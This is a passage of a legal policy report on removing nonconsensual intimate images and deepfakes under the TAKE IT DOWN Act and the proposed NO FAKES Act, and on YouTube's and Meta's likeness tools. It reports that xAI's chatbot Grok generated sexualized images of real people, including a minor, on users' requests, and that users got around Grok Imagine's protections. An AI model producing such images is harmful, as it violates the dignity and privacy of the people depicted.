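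The Act does not require official identification, unlike X's old form for reporting nudity. This means victims don't have to send personal documents to a site that is already hosting their pictures, but it also makes it easier to send a request in someone else's name.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", so a victim does not have to report every post separately, unlike with copyright notices. Platforms usually find copies with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file, because identical files produce the same code. The FTC suggests that platforms keep the hashes of removed images to block reposts. It also suggests, but does not require, sharing them with StopNCII.org, or with a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the image shows a minor, so that other platforms can block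 the images.

*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, lists the meaning of "reasonable efforts" among the open questions. The word "identical" may matter more, because anyone who crops or mirrors a picture, or asks an AI model for a slightly different one, has made a new image rather than an identical copy, and the victim probably has to report it separately.

### Enforcement so far

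A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" is treated as if it had broken an FTC rule and risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that the Act gives victims no express right to sue, so they have to rely on the FTC to enforce it. Since 2022, another federal law has let victims sue over the disclosure of real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers forgeries.

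In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, X and Automattic, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that has ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one.

A day later the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In its published letter template, the FTC (2026) gave the companies 48 hours to get in touch with a plan for complying. The agency described potential violations, in particular the lack of any process for removal requests, but stated that it had made no formal finding. The penalty provision cited in the letter applies to companies that knew, or should have known, that a rule prohibited their conduct, so recipients would find it hard to claim ignorance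 later.

By early December 2026, no FTC lawsuit or settlement under the Act had become public, nor had the number of complaints received. The agency was still publicizing the law. It published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) in September and scheduled an event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), for December. Half a year is a short time for a federal investigation, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that platforms are complying. Complaint figures or a repeat of the Michigan audit would be more informative.

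Federal prosecutors have moved faster under the Act's criminal part. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domain names of sites that had published fake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law, describes these as the first domain seizures under the Act. By July there had been a flurry of prosecutions, some of which raised serious questions, according to a report covered in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Seizing a domain name cuts off a whole site's address, whereas a removal request affects only one image and its copies, and a site that exists to publish such images may ignore it.

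### Why removing is cheaper than refusing

Suppose a platform thinks a request has a 1 percent chance of being valid. If it wrongly refuses, it may owe $53,088, so the expected penalty for refusing is 1 percent of that, or about $531. The expected penalty for removing the post is zero, even if the post was lawful. Few posts earn a platform close to $531, so a platform that cared only about money would remove the post.

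The calculation unrealistically assumes that the FTC obtains the maximum penalty for every wrongful refusal. The last column of the table assumes that it penalizes only one in 1,000.

| Chance that the request is valid | Expected penalty if the FTC penalizes every wrongful refusal | Expected penalty if it penalizes one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $26,544 | $26.54 |
| 10% | $5,309 | $5.31 |
| 1% | $531 | $0.53 |
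| 0.1% | $53 | $0.05 |

Even 53 cents is probably more than a platform earns from a post that a few dozen people see. Having a person check the request costs even more. A platform can avoid both the penalty and the cost of checking by removing the post, so checking pays off only if the lawful posts it saves are worth more than the reviewer's time.

Uploaders have little recourse because the TAKE IT DOWN Act, unlike the copyright procedure, has no counter-notice. The Act also does not protect a platform that restores an image if the removal request later proves valid.

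Suing the platform is unlikely to help either, because the Act protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. That protection applies only where facts or circumstances make the unlawful publishing "apparent", so a platform that removes everything without looking may not qualify. Such a platform hardly needs the protection, though, since platforms' terms of service usually let them remove what they like.

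The Act also sets no penalty for a false request, so someone could pose as the person in a picture, or as that person's representative, and have a lawful image removed. Copyright law does have a rule against misrepresentation, though people are seldom held liable under it.

Platforms do not always choose the cheapest course, though. Automattic rejects most of the copyright notices sent to WordPress.com, even though it could owe damages for wrongly rejecting one. The Act requires only reasonable compliance, so a platform that records a sensible reason for refusing a request should have a defense. The FTC seems to expect some refusals, because its guidance asks platforms to tell people why they left an image up.

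### Free speech and the cost of delay

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) argues that the law "spells trouble" for any service that hosts other people's content. One objection is that the removal duty may cover more than the crime does. Publishing an image of an adult is not a crime if the image is a matter of public concern or shows something the person voluntarily exposed in public or in a commercial setting. The removal section contains neither exception. Someone who marched naked in a protest could perhaps demand that a platform remove a news photograph of the march, even though publishing it was not a crime.

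Supporters reply that the law covers a narrow category. Bond (2025), a lawyer and former Justice Department official, called it a "constitutional, targeted approach" in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a memorandum to members of the House of Representatives.

The Act's narrow scope does help with accuracy. A reviewer can see within seconds whether a picture shows nudity. A request against a critical article or a video of a clothed politician is almost certainly invalid, so a platform can reject it with almost no risk of a penalty. Consent is much harder to judge, because a leaked video can look exactly like one that its performers published themselves. Wrongful removals will therefore probably mostly affect adult performers, artists and others who publish nudity lawfully.

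Delay also does unusual damage here, because a victim cannot undo colleagues or relatives having seen an intimate image, and anyone who saved it can post it again. A wrongly removed picture can go back up later, usually with little loss unless it was news. A large platform can meet the 48-hour limit, as X did with the Michigan copyright notices. The websites in the companion study rarely acted that fast, so a deadline the FTC enforced would make the most difference on those sites.

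Some commentators think the law is too weak in places. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) criticizes an exemption for people who publish intimate images of themselves, which a former partner who appears in a video with the victim might use as a defense to a criminal charge. The article also points out that Congress made noncompliance an unfair or deceptive practice instead of creating an exception to Section 230, as it had for sex trafficking. The first platform the FTC sues may well argue that Section 230 still protects it.

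### When the platform's own model makes the picture

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users inside X. Molander's *Undressing the Law* describes how, in December 2025, people began asking it to alter photographs of real people, often to remove their clothes or dress them in something revealing, and the results flooded the platform. One target was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. According to NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, she found a sexualized image of herself with her toddler's backpack in the background. Another showed her at 14.

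Musk at first joined in. He asked Grok to put his own head on a bikini picture and replied "perfect", according to Masnick (2026) in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). After reports that users were doing the same to children, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

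The platform duties had not yet begun, and they would have covered only some of these pictures. Lawyers and congressional staff told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the Act clearly covers nudes but might not cover pictures of someone in a bikini. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Salon that many of the skimpiest bikini pictures could be illegal. She urged people to send removal requests anyway, because the law gives companies a reason to remove questionable material. That incentive worries free-speech advocates, but it would help people whose pictures may fall just outside the definition.

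The criminal part fits badly too, because it punishes a person who "knowingly" publishes the image. When Grok posts a picture in reply to a request, the user has asked for it but has not posted it, and perhaps nobody at xAI knows it exists. A prosecutor could argue that the user published the picture through Grok, but that reading stretches the meaning of "publish".

A more basic limit is that the removal duty covers one image at a time. After X removes a reported picture, Grok can produce a different one from the same photograph in seconds, and the victim has to report that one too. The Act doesn't require companies to stop their models from making such images.

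The FTC's warnings to the nudify companies have the same weakness. Those companies could meet the removal duty by adding a request form and answering requests on time, and still offer the tool. If a site shows the fake only to the customer who ordered it, the victim will probably never know to report it.

### xAI's suit against Minnesota

Minnesota tried to prevent these images from being made, as the European Union has done with its own ban on "nudifier" tools. The state's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), a blog post drawing on local news reports, puts the maximum penalty at $500,000, more than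 nine times the federal one, and adds that victims can sue for damages. Only one state legislator voted against the bill.

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, and asked two days later for an emergency order. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* follows the case from there. Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on 31 July and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. He held that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

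On 2 October the regional federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges gave no reasons in their one-sentence order, so their view of the ban remains largely unclear. xAI told the court that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people, and it has begun suing users it alleges got around them. Minnesota says it passed the ban to fight the child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate.

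Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has little sympathy for Musk but expects courts to strike down the law. He points out that child sexual abuse material is already illegal and that the ban is not limited to images of minors. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's highest court upheld that law in 2020 because it applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent and had reason to know that the subject expected privacy. It also had exceptions for journalism, medicine and education. Masnick considers the new ban far too broad by that standard.

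Minnesota's difficulty is that the new law applies as soon as a tool makes an image, even if nobody else ever sees it, while the older law punished people for sharing images. The state can reply that most victims learn of a fake only after it has spread, when a removal request can no longer prevent much of the harm. But it would also have to convince the courts that a narrower law, such as one aimed at tools that ignore consent, would not work as well.

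## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed takedown right in face and voice

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act, is a bill before the US Senate that would give every person a federal right to control digital replicas of their face and voice. People would be able to have unauthorized replicas removed without a court order. The bill would cover fakes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out, such as the probiotic videos of Professor David Taylor-Robinson.

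Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's summary, lists four versions in about three years: a 2023 draft, bills in 2024 and 2025 that did not pass, and the current bill, S. 4591, which senators introduced on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the text with its own version and reported it on 24 June. The bill now awaits a vote of the full Senate. Both texts appear in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

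### A property right for everyone

The right would belong to every human being, famous or not. A claimant would not have to prove goodwill, which an English passing off case requires, or own a trademark or similar right. The bill sets no citizenship condition, so a British professor could presumably send a notice to an American platform.

People could not sell the right during their lifetime, but they could license it for up to 10 years. The license would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A license for a minor could last five years at most and would need a court's approval. After a person's death, the right would pass to the heirs for 10 years. They could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept using the likeness commercially. The committee made renewal easier by counting the continued sale of an old recording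 or film as use.

EFF fears that people will sign the right away without noticing. A coalition letter it joined gives as examples a background actor who signs a release on set and someone who clicks through a platform's terms of service. The required description of uses would limit such licenses, but courts would have to decide how specific it must be and whether a click counts as a signature. Licenses under union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these limits.

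The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person never performed, or in which someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of a real performance, as happened to the footage of Taylor-Robinson's conference talk. Remixing or remastering a recording with the copyright holder's permission does not count.

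The bill would prohibit making a replica available to the public without permission. Making one in private would remain legal, unlike under Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. The bill would also prohibit offering a product that is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of "specifically identified" people, has little other commercial use, or is promoted for that purpose. A website selling a clone of one singer's voice would probably break this rule, but a general voice-cloning tool would not, even though its users could clone the same singer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that anyone in an old photograph could shut down a tool that animates photos. The wording makes that unlikely, since such a tool works on any photograph and does not target particular people. For the same reason, the rule would probably not cover most "nudify" tools.

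The bill classifies the new right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under it. American courts still disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from right of publicity claims, and the bill would settle that question for digital replicas.

### News, documentary, satire and parody

Some unauthorized replicas would be lawful:

- **News.** A genuine news, public affairs or sports report may use a replica that is its subject or is materially relevant to it.
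- **Documentary and biography.** A work may portray a person as themselves, with some fictionalization, unless it gives the false impression of being an authentic recording in which they took part.
- **Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody.** The use must be "consistent with the public interest" in "bona fide" work of these kinds.
- **Fleeting or negligible uses.**
- **Advertisements** for works in any of these groups, if the replica is relevant to the work.

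None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit libraries, archives and schools get separate exemptions. The committee also changed the takedown procedure to exclude characters that players create or customize inside a video game.

### How a notice would work

The procedure resembles the copyright one, with some important changes.

1. **Registering an agent.** A platform that mainly hosts users' uploads must register a contact, called a designated agent, with the Copyright Office. If it has not done so within 90 days, the law presumes that it is not making a good-faith effort to comply. Search engines, web hosts, app stores and online shops may register too, and gain access to the safe harbor if they do.
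2. **Notice.** The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the person, locates the material and gives contact details. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies. A representative must also swear, under penalty of perjury, to having the person's authority.
3. **Removal.** The platform takes the material down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides.
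4. **Later copies.** A platform that mainly hosts uploads must also remove copies that match the material's digital fingerprint, if users upload them after the platform has processed the notice.
5. **Counter-notice.** The uploader explains why the removal was a mistake, under penalty of perjury, and gives an address and telephone number. The uploader must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and sign on paper in front of a notary.
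6. **Restoration.** If the platform "opts to replace" the material, it waits at least 14 days after receiving the counter-notice. If the complainant sues, it must take the material down again.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove content, but this bill sets no deadline in hours. Its feasibility standard could turn out stricter, since a large platform can remove a video within minutes, but a victim would need a court to enforce it.

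The fingerprint duty is also narrower than Cato's description of it as a requirement to filter out all current and future content containing the replica. Under the bill, a fingerprint has to be unique to one piece of material, so a cropped or re-recorded version may not match. Copies already online when the notice arrives need separate notices. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is better for victims on that point, because platforms must look for existing identical copies after a single request.

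A person who claims to be the victim does not have to prove their identity or swear to anything, but the uploader needs a notary. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes restoration as automatic when nobody sues within 14 days. The bill's text leaves the choice to the platform, so an uploader could complete every step and still get nothing back. The platform risks nothing under the bill by refusing, and if it is willing to restore the material, it has no deadline for doing so. The 14-day wait also means that a platform that removes a political parody in the last two weeks of a campaign cannot safely restore it before the vote.

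A complainant could also subpoena the platform for the uploader's identity. They would give a federal court clerk a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that they want the identity only to protect their rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the platform would have to hand over the identifying information it has. That would help a victim whose impersonator uses a real name and an American bank account. Cato objects that no judge would review the claim first, and that courts usually demand evidence before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The objection has force because these subpoenas could concern criticism of the person requesting the name, whereas copyright subpoenas mostly concern copied files.

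### What each side could owe

A person who wins a lawsuit under the bill would receive either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, whichever is larger.

| Defendant | Fixed sum for an unauthorized replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure | $25,000 per work |
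| Platform that has not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

At $5,000 each, 150 displays are enough to reach the $750,000 limit. A court could add punitive damages for deliberate violations. A losing defendant would have to pay the claimant's legal fees, but a losing claimant would have to pay the defendant's only if the claimant sued in bad faith.

Ordinary users have more protection than the table suggests. An individual is liable only if they know the material is an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoid finding out, and they can escape liability by removing it promptly once they learn what it is.

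Platforms face greater financial risk. According to Cato, a technology trade association calculated that about 1,300 uploads could expose one service to more than $1 billion. That is roughly right at $750,000 per upload, but this rate applies only to a service that made no good-faith effort. A service with a functioning procedure that wrongly refused 1,300 notices would owe $32.5 million in fixed damages. NetChoice, another industry group, argues that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 pushes platforms to remove too much. But the gap mainly rewards a platform for having a procedure, and a platform with one can still refuse doubtful notices.

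The $25,000 itself is the stronger incentive. As under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, removing a doubtful post costs less than refusing to. If every wronged person sued, refusing a notice with a 10 percent chance of being valid would cost an average of $2,500 plus the claimant's legal fees. Many would not sue, but they could do so without waiting for the FTC to act.

### Penalties for false notices

The bill goes further against false complaints than the copyright procedure does, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no penalty for them. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice would owe $25,000 per notice, or actual damages and certain legal costs if those are higher. This covers lies about whether the material is an unauthorized replica, whether an exclusion applies, and whether the sender has authority to act for the person shown. Failing to consider any one of these questions in good faith would count as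 a knowing lie. The uploader or the platform could sue. The rule on authority would also avoid a gap that a California judge found in copyright law, where the misrepresentation clause did not cover false claims of ownership.

A fixed sum helps uploaders because someone who loses a joke video for two weeks can seldom prove much financial loss. But it may not cover a lawsuit, because the bill awards legal costs to the "recipient" of a false notice. Read literally, that means the platform, so an uploader might have to pay a lawyer out of the $25,000.

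The duty to consider the exclusions resembles copyright owners' duty to consider fair use, and neither requires a reasonable conclusion. In a coalition letter about the previous version, the digital rights group CDT (2025) objected that neither the review nor the notice had to be objectively reasonable, and the current text still lacks that requirement. A politician who considered whether a video was satire and sincerely concluded that it was malicious would probably owe nothing, even if that conclusion was unreasonable. The Massachusetts ruling on the Waltham television station suggests that a judge may accept very little consideration as enough.

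The penalty also applies to counter-notices. An uploader who claims an exclusion without properly considering whether it applies could owe $25,000, five times the fixed sum for posting the replica. That risk will discourage some people with a good defense from contesting the removal of a meme, but it won't deter an impostor abroad who files false notices under an invented name.

### Testing the definition

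Suppose someone posts a realistic video of a senator singing about their own voting record, with the caption "AI parody". The bill rules out any defense based on a disclaimer or an AI label, so the video would have to qualify as bona fide parody, which it probably would. A court might still treat the caption as a sign of honest intent. Ignoring labels makes sense for advertising, as the case of Eddie Irvine's doctored photograph suggests, but it means parody creators can't rely on the simplest precaution available to them.

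The bill does not cover a human impersonator on film, because the footage is not computer-generated. It can cover an AI-made face that happens to resemble a real person. The committee added a limit on liability for "purely coincidental" resemblance, but it protects the creator only if the real person lacks public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. A film studio whose AI-generated character happened to look like a famous actor would therefore not have this defense. The studio would still not be liable until it knew about the resemblance, and it could avoid liability by withdrawing the character promptly.

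The definition does not cover style, so a new song that imitates a singer's phrasing and favorite chords in someone else's voice is not covered. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) overstates the bill's scope when it describes the bill as creating a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style".

If a fraudster posts a deepfake of a bank's spokesman recommending a fake investment, the spokesman could send a takedown notice. The bank could not do so in its own right, because the bill protects only the voice and likeness of human beings. It could act as the spokesman's representative or obtain a license in advance. If the spokesman had left on bad terms, the bank might have to rely on trademark law. If the spokesman were an AI-generated character not based on a real person, no one would hold the right.

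The same limit applies to the fake RTÉ bulletin about the Irish election. The newsreader, the political correspondent and Catherine Connolly could each complain. RTÉ could not complain about its copied logo and studio design, although it probably had the strongest claim of the four under existing law. The main exception is record companies, which could send notices and sue over replicas of recording artists they have under exclusive contract.

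The bill probably would not cover a scammer who used the spokesman's cloned voice to telephone one customer. Its definition of a digital replica includes a "transmission", but the acts it prohibits concern replicas that reach the public.

A text-only chatbot that uses a real person's name does not count as a digital replica, however well it imitates their writing, because it has no voice or face. The person would have no claim under the bill even if the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in their name. Adding an ordinary photograph would not change this, since a photograph is not computer-generated. An AI-made portrait or synthetic voice would meet the definition, but the chatbot's words still would not. The ban on "digital twins" proposed by the British MP Chi Onwurah would cover such a chatbot.

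### Is satire safe?

The sponsors respond that the bill explicitly protects satire. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office lists the exclusions and the new counter-notice among the safeguards for free speech. The bill's text partly supports this. Its definition covers only highly realistic replicas, which leaves out cartoons and written jokes. The documentary exclusion has a condition about false impressions, but the satire exclusion does not, so a parody does not lose protection merely because some viewers think it is real.

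Critics reply that the list is closed and its terms are vague. Cato points out that the First Amendment does not require speech to be "bona fide" or in the public interest, and that an offended politician could argue that criticism was neither. According to Cato, Senator Peter Welch said at the committee's meeting the bill was needed against an AI-made advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman and a sponsor of the House version, because the advertisement "was not satire".

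Welch's argument does not settle the matter, because the bill's exclusion also covers commentary and criticism, and an attack advertisement is usually criticism. A court would have to decide whether it is still "bona fide" criticism if it shows an opponent saying words they never said. The bill does not define "bona fide", and judges could easily disagree. FIRE, a free-speech group, raised a similar concern about the news exemption in an earlier version. That exemption applies only if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it, a looser condition that most honest news reports should meet.

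The bill threatens satire more through platform takedowns than through court rulings. EFF says the bill does not protect a platform's judgment that something is satire, and the text supports this. If a platform has an objectively reasonable belief that a video is not a digital replica, for example because it thinks the recording is genuine, it owes only actual damages if it is wrong. That limit does not apply to an equally reasonable belief that a replica is satire. The platform can keep its safe harbor by removing the video and restoring it after a counter-notice, but the satirist must first find a notary, give their name and address to the person they mocked, and wait two weeks.

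Congress could reduce the problem while keeping the takedown right. Extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exclusions would let platforms refuse notices against obvious parody, and making restoration compulsory would make counter-notices useful. Neither change would prevent the removal of a fraudulent video like the one of Taylor-Robinson.

### From a unanimous committee to a blocked vote

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. The sponsors describe the vote as unanimous, but a voice vote does not record individual positions. Four members expressed concerns, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026): Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla. Padilla thought the bill had improved but that its duties still needed tailoring for services such as music streaming and smaller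 platforms. Cruz questioned whether it protected AI parody well enough, Complete Music Update (2026) reported.

The bill's supporters include OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok, Disney, the major record companies, the American Medical Association and groups that campaign against sexual abuse. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA published a letter of support with more than 16,000 signatures. The bill's opponents are also varied and include the American Civil Liberties Union, Cato and NetChoice. NetChoice also complains that the bill fails to create one national standard. The bill would override many new state laws on replicas, but it would leave in place state rules on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, and claims that existed on 2 January 2025, such as those under Tennessee's 2024 law on voice and likeness.

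On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz did so, although he had supported the bill in committee. He asked whether the law might reach the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting. Most of The Onion's work is written and would fall outside the definition, though a realistic doctored picture would need the exclusion for satire. Trump's images better illustrate his concern, because people disagree about which of them are jokes.

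Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, replied that the bill was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz and Blackburn, both Republicans, had also fought over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and Blackburn had tried to include NO FAKES in a larger package on that subject. The parody question may therefore not be the only obstacle. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when Donaldson wrote in June. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

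## How platforms handle impersonation reports themselves

In the United States, a fake that is neither intimate nor an infringement of copyright or trademark usually comes down only if the platform's own rules forbid it. Unless Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, most victims depend on procedures that platforms design and run, and the platforms decide the cases themselves. YouTube, which has one of the most elaborate procedures, searches for fakes of people who register their faces. This helps victims find out sooner, which legal deadlines cannot do.

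### YouTube's search for altered faces

YouTube developed its likeness detection tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and tested it with popular creators such as MrBeast. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators who earn money through YouTube's Partner Program got the tool in October 2025, followed by a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 and performers represented by talent agencies in April. Creators aged 18 or over have been able to enroll since May, though YouTube still calls the tool experimental and does not offer it in every country. In December, YouTube brought enrollment to its mobile app (Bell, 2026, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*).

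YouTube describes the process this way:

1. **Enrollment.** The person agrees to a biometric search and submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. Verification can take five days. From the selfie video and the person's own uploads, YouTube builds a template, a mathematical description of the face.
2. **Scan.** Software checks each newly uploaded video once for enrolled faces.
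3. **Match list.** The person sees videos in which their face may be altered or AI-generated, and can filter them by views or by the size of the channel.
4. **Choice.** For each match, the person can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, send a copyright notice if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up.
5. **Decision.** YouTube reviews the removal request and emails the result. Its reviewers may see a still from the selfie video to help them recognize the person.

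The list can include genuine clips, which YouTube will not remove on privacy grounds, and it can miss fakes. Rijo notes that the tool does not scan older videos, so if someone enrolls after discovering one fake, it will not find others already online.

The search has so far matched only faces. On 4 December 2026, YouTube began offering musicians a tool that finds AI imitations of their singing (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). RedShark News' *YouTube adds tools and ramps up protection for creators* (2026) reported in October that YouTube would also add speaking voices to the search later in the year, to make its matching more accurate. Until then, the search will probably miss a cloned voice played over a picture of a landscape, and the victim has to find and report it.

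### What YouTube weighs, and how the uploader can answer

YouTube does not promise to remove a match. Under the policy it introduced in 2024, as Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* reports, it considers:

- whether the video is synthetic or altered, and whether viewers are told so
- whether it is realistic and identifies one particular person
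- whether it is parody or satire, or has other value to the public
- whether it shows a well-known person in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate

Most of these factors would weigh against the probiotic videos impersonating Professor David Taylor-Robinson, and he would not have to prove that he has customers, as he would in an English passing off claim. Outcomes for political satire are harder to predict. YouTube promises in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to preserve parody of world leaders, but it does not rank the factors, so a satirist cannot tell which one will decide the case.

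YouTube notifies the uploader of a privacy complaint and gives them 48 hours to act on it, according to Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. This gives an honest uploader time to cut a few seconds from a video, but it also gives a scammer two more days of views.

A complaint can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which uploaders can contest a claim: the person gave explicit consent, the video is parody or in the public interest, the footage is genuine, or the person does not appear in it. Allowing disputes over genuine footage protects people who post a real recording that its subject wants to disown, though someone who filmed a politician on a phone may struggle to prove that the clip is real.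 Labeling a video as AI-generated is not a defense, because Google says a label does not give permission to use a person's likeness.

Disputing a likeness claim on YouTube is less daunting than sending a copyright counter-notice because the uploader does not have to accept a court's jurisdiction, and the claim does not put a strike (a formal penalty) on the channel. But in its announcement, YouTube set no time limit for deciding disputes and did not say whether a person reviews each one.

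YouTube also announced that the uploader would see who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness the system had detected. On its *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content* form, however, YouTube promises not to release a complainant's name without consent. It is unclear how this promise fits with the announcement. Whether the name is disclosed could matter a great deal to someone complaining about a stalker, although a likeness claim probably reveals less than X's copyright procedure, which passed on a street address.

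No statute penalizes YouTube for refusing a likeness request. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) notes that likeness, unlike copyright, has no federal framework. YouTube can therefore leave up videos that may be satire without risking the kind of penalty that makes platforms cautious about intimate images. For the same reason, a victim in the United States whose request YouTube wrongly refuses has few ways to challenge the decision, whereas European law provides outside appeals.

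YouTube has not published how many people have enrolled, how many matches the tool has found or how many removals followed. It declined to say who was in the March 2026 pilot, even when Axios asked specifically about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes the company as calling the number of removals "very small". That could mean that most matches are harmless fan videos or that YouTube refuses most requests.

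### Giving YouTube a face to protect it

Enrollment means victims don't have to search for impersonations themselves, but it gives Google their legal name, identity document and face template. YouTube keeps the template, name and selfie video for up to three years after the person last signs in, and deletes them if the person turns the feature off. It asks separately for permission to use face and voice templates to improve its detection models. Privacy advocates warn that the system could make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*.

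The exchange makes more sense for a film star, whose face is already widely seen and who is faked every week, than for a private person, who may never be faked. A private person would also have to repeat the exchange on every platform that offered such a tool. The fakes of Taylor-Robinson appeared on TikTok and Instagram, so enrolling with YouTube would not have helped him.

To find enrolled faces, YouTube's software has to detect every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on people who have not enrolled and cannot identify them. Children cannot enroll, but a guardian can send a complaint for them.

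The identity check makes it harder to file false complaints. The men in Vietnam whom Google sued over fraudulent copyright notices would have struggled if each of their many accounts had needed an identity document and a matching face. But anyone can skip enrollment and use the privacy form, which asks for a typed signature. YouTube warns that false information on the form can lead to an account's suspension, but losing one account matters little to someone who has dozens.

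### Fake accounts and copied logos

An organization has no face to enroll in YouTube's tool, but it can protect the people who appear for it. Rijo reports that France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, agreed in April 2026 to adopt the tool for its presenters. A similar arrangement at RTÉ might have caught the copies of its newsreader in the Connolly video on YouTube, but not a bulletin that used only RTÉ's logo and studio design.

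Organizations mostly rely on older complaint forms to report misuse of their names and logos. Instagram, which Meta owns, accepts impersonation reports from the person impersonated or a representative and asks for an identity document. A company with a registered trademark can use Meta's trademark form instead, giving the registration details and links to the infringing accounts or posts. Meta also lets these companies search its services for uses of their marks.

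Platforms have a legal reason to take trademark complaints seriously, because Section 230 does not protect them from federal trademark claims. In a 2010 case about counterfeit Tiffany jewelry on eBay, a federal appeals court said that an online marketplace can be liable if it keeps serving a seller it knows is infringing. eBay won largely because it removed the listings Tiffany reported. A small charity or residents' group without a registered mark can still report a fake account, but it has much less legal leverage if the platform does nothing.

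### The fake Ronaldo advertisement

Meta uses face matching differently from YouTube. In October 2024 it began testing the technology against "celeb-bait", advertisements that use a famous face to lure people into scams. When Meta's software flags an advertisement as suspicious, it compares the face with the celebrity's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta judges the offer to be a scam, it blocks the advertisement. The celebrity does not have to find or report the fake. The system was not designed for private people or ordinary posts.

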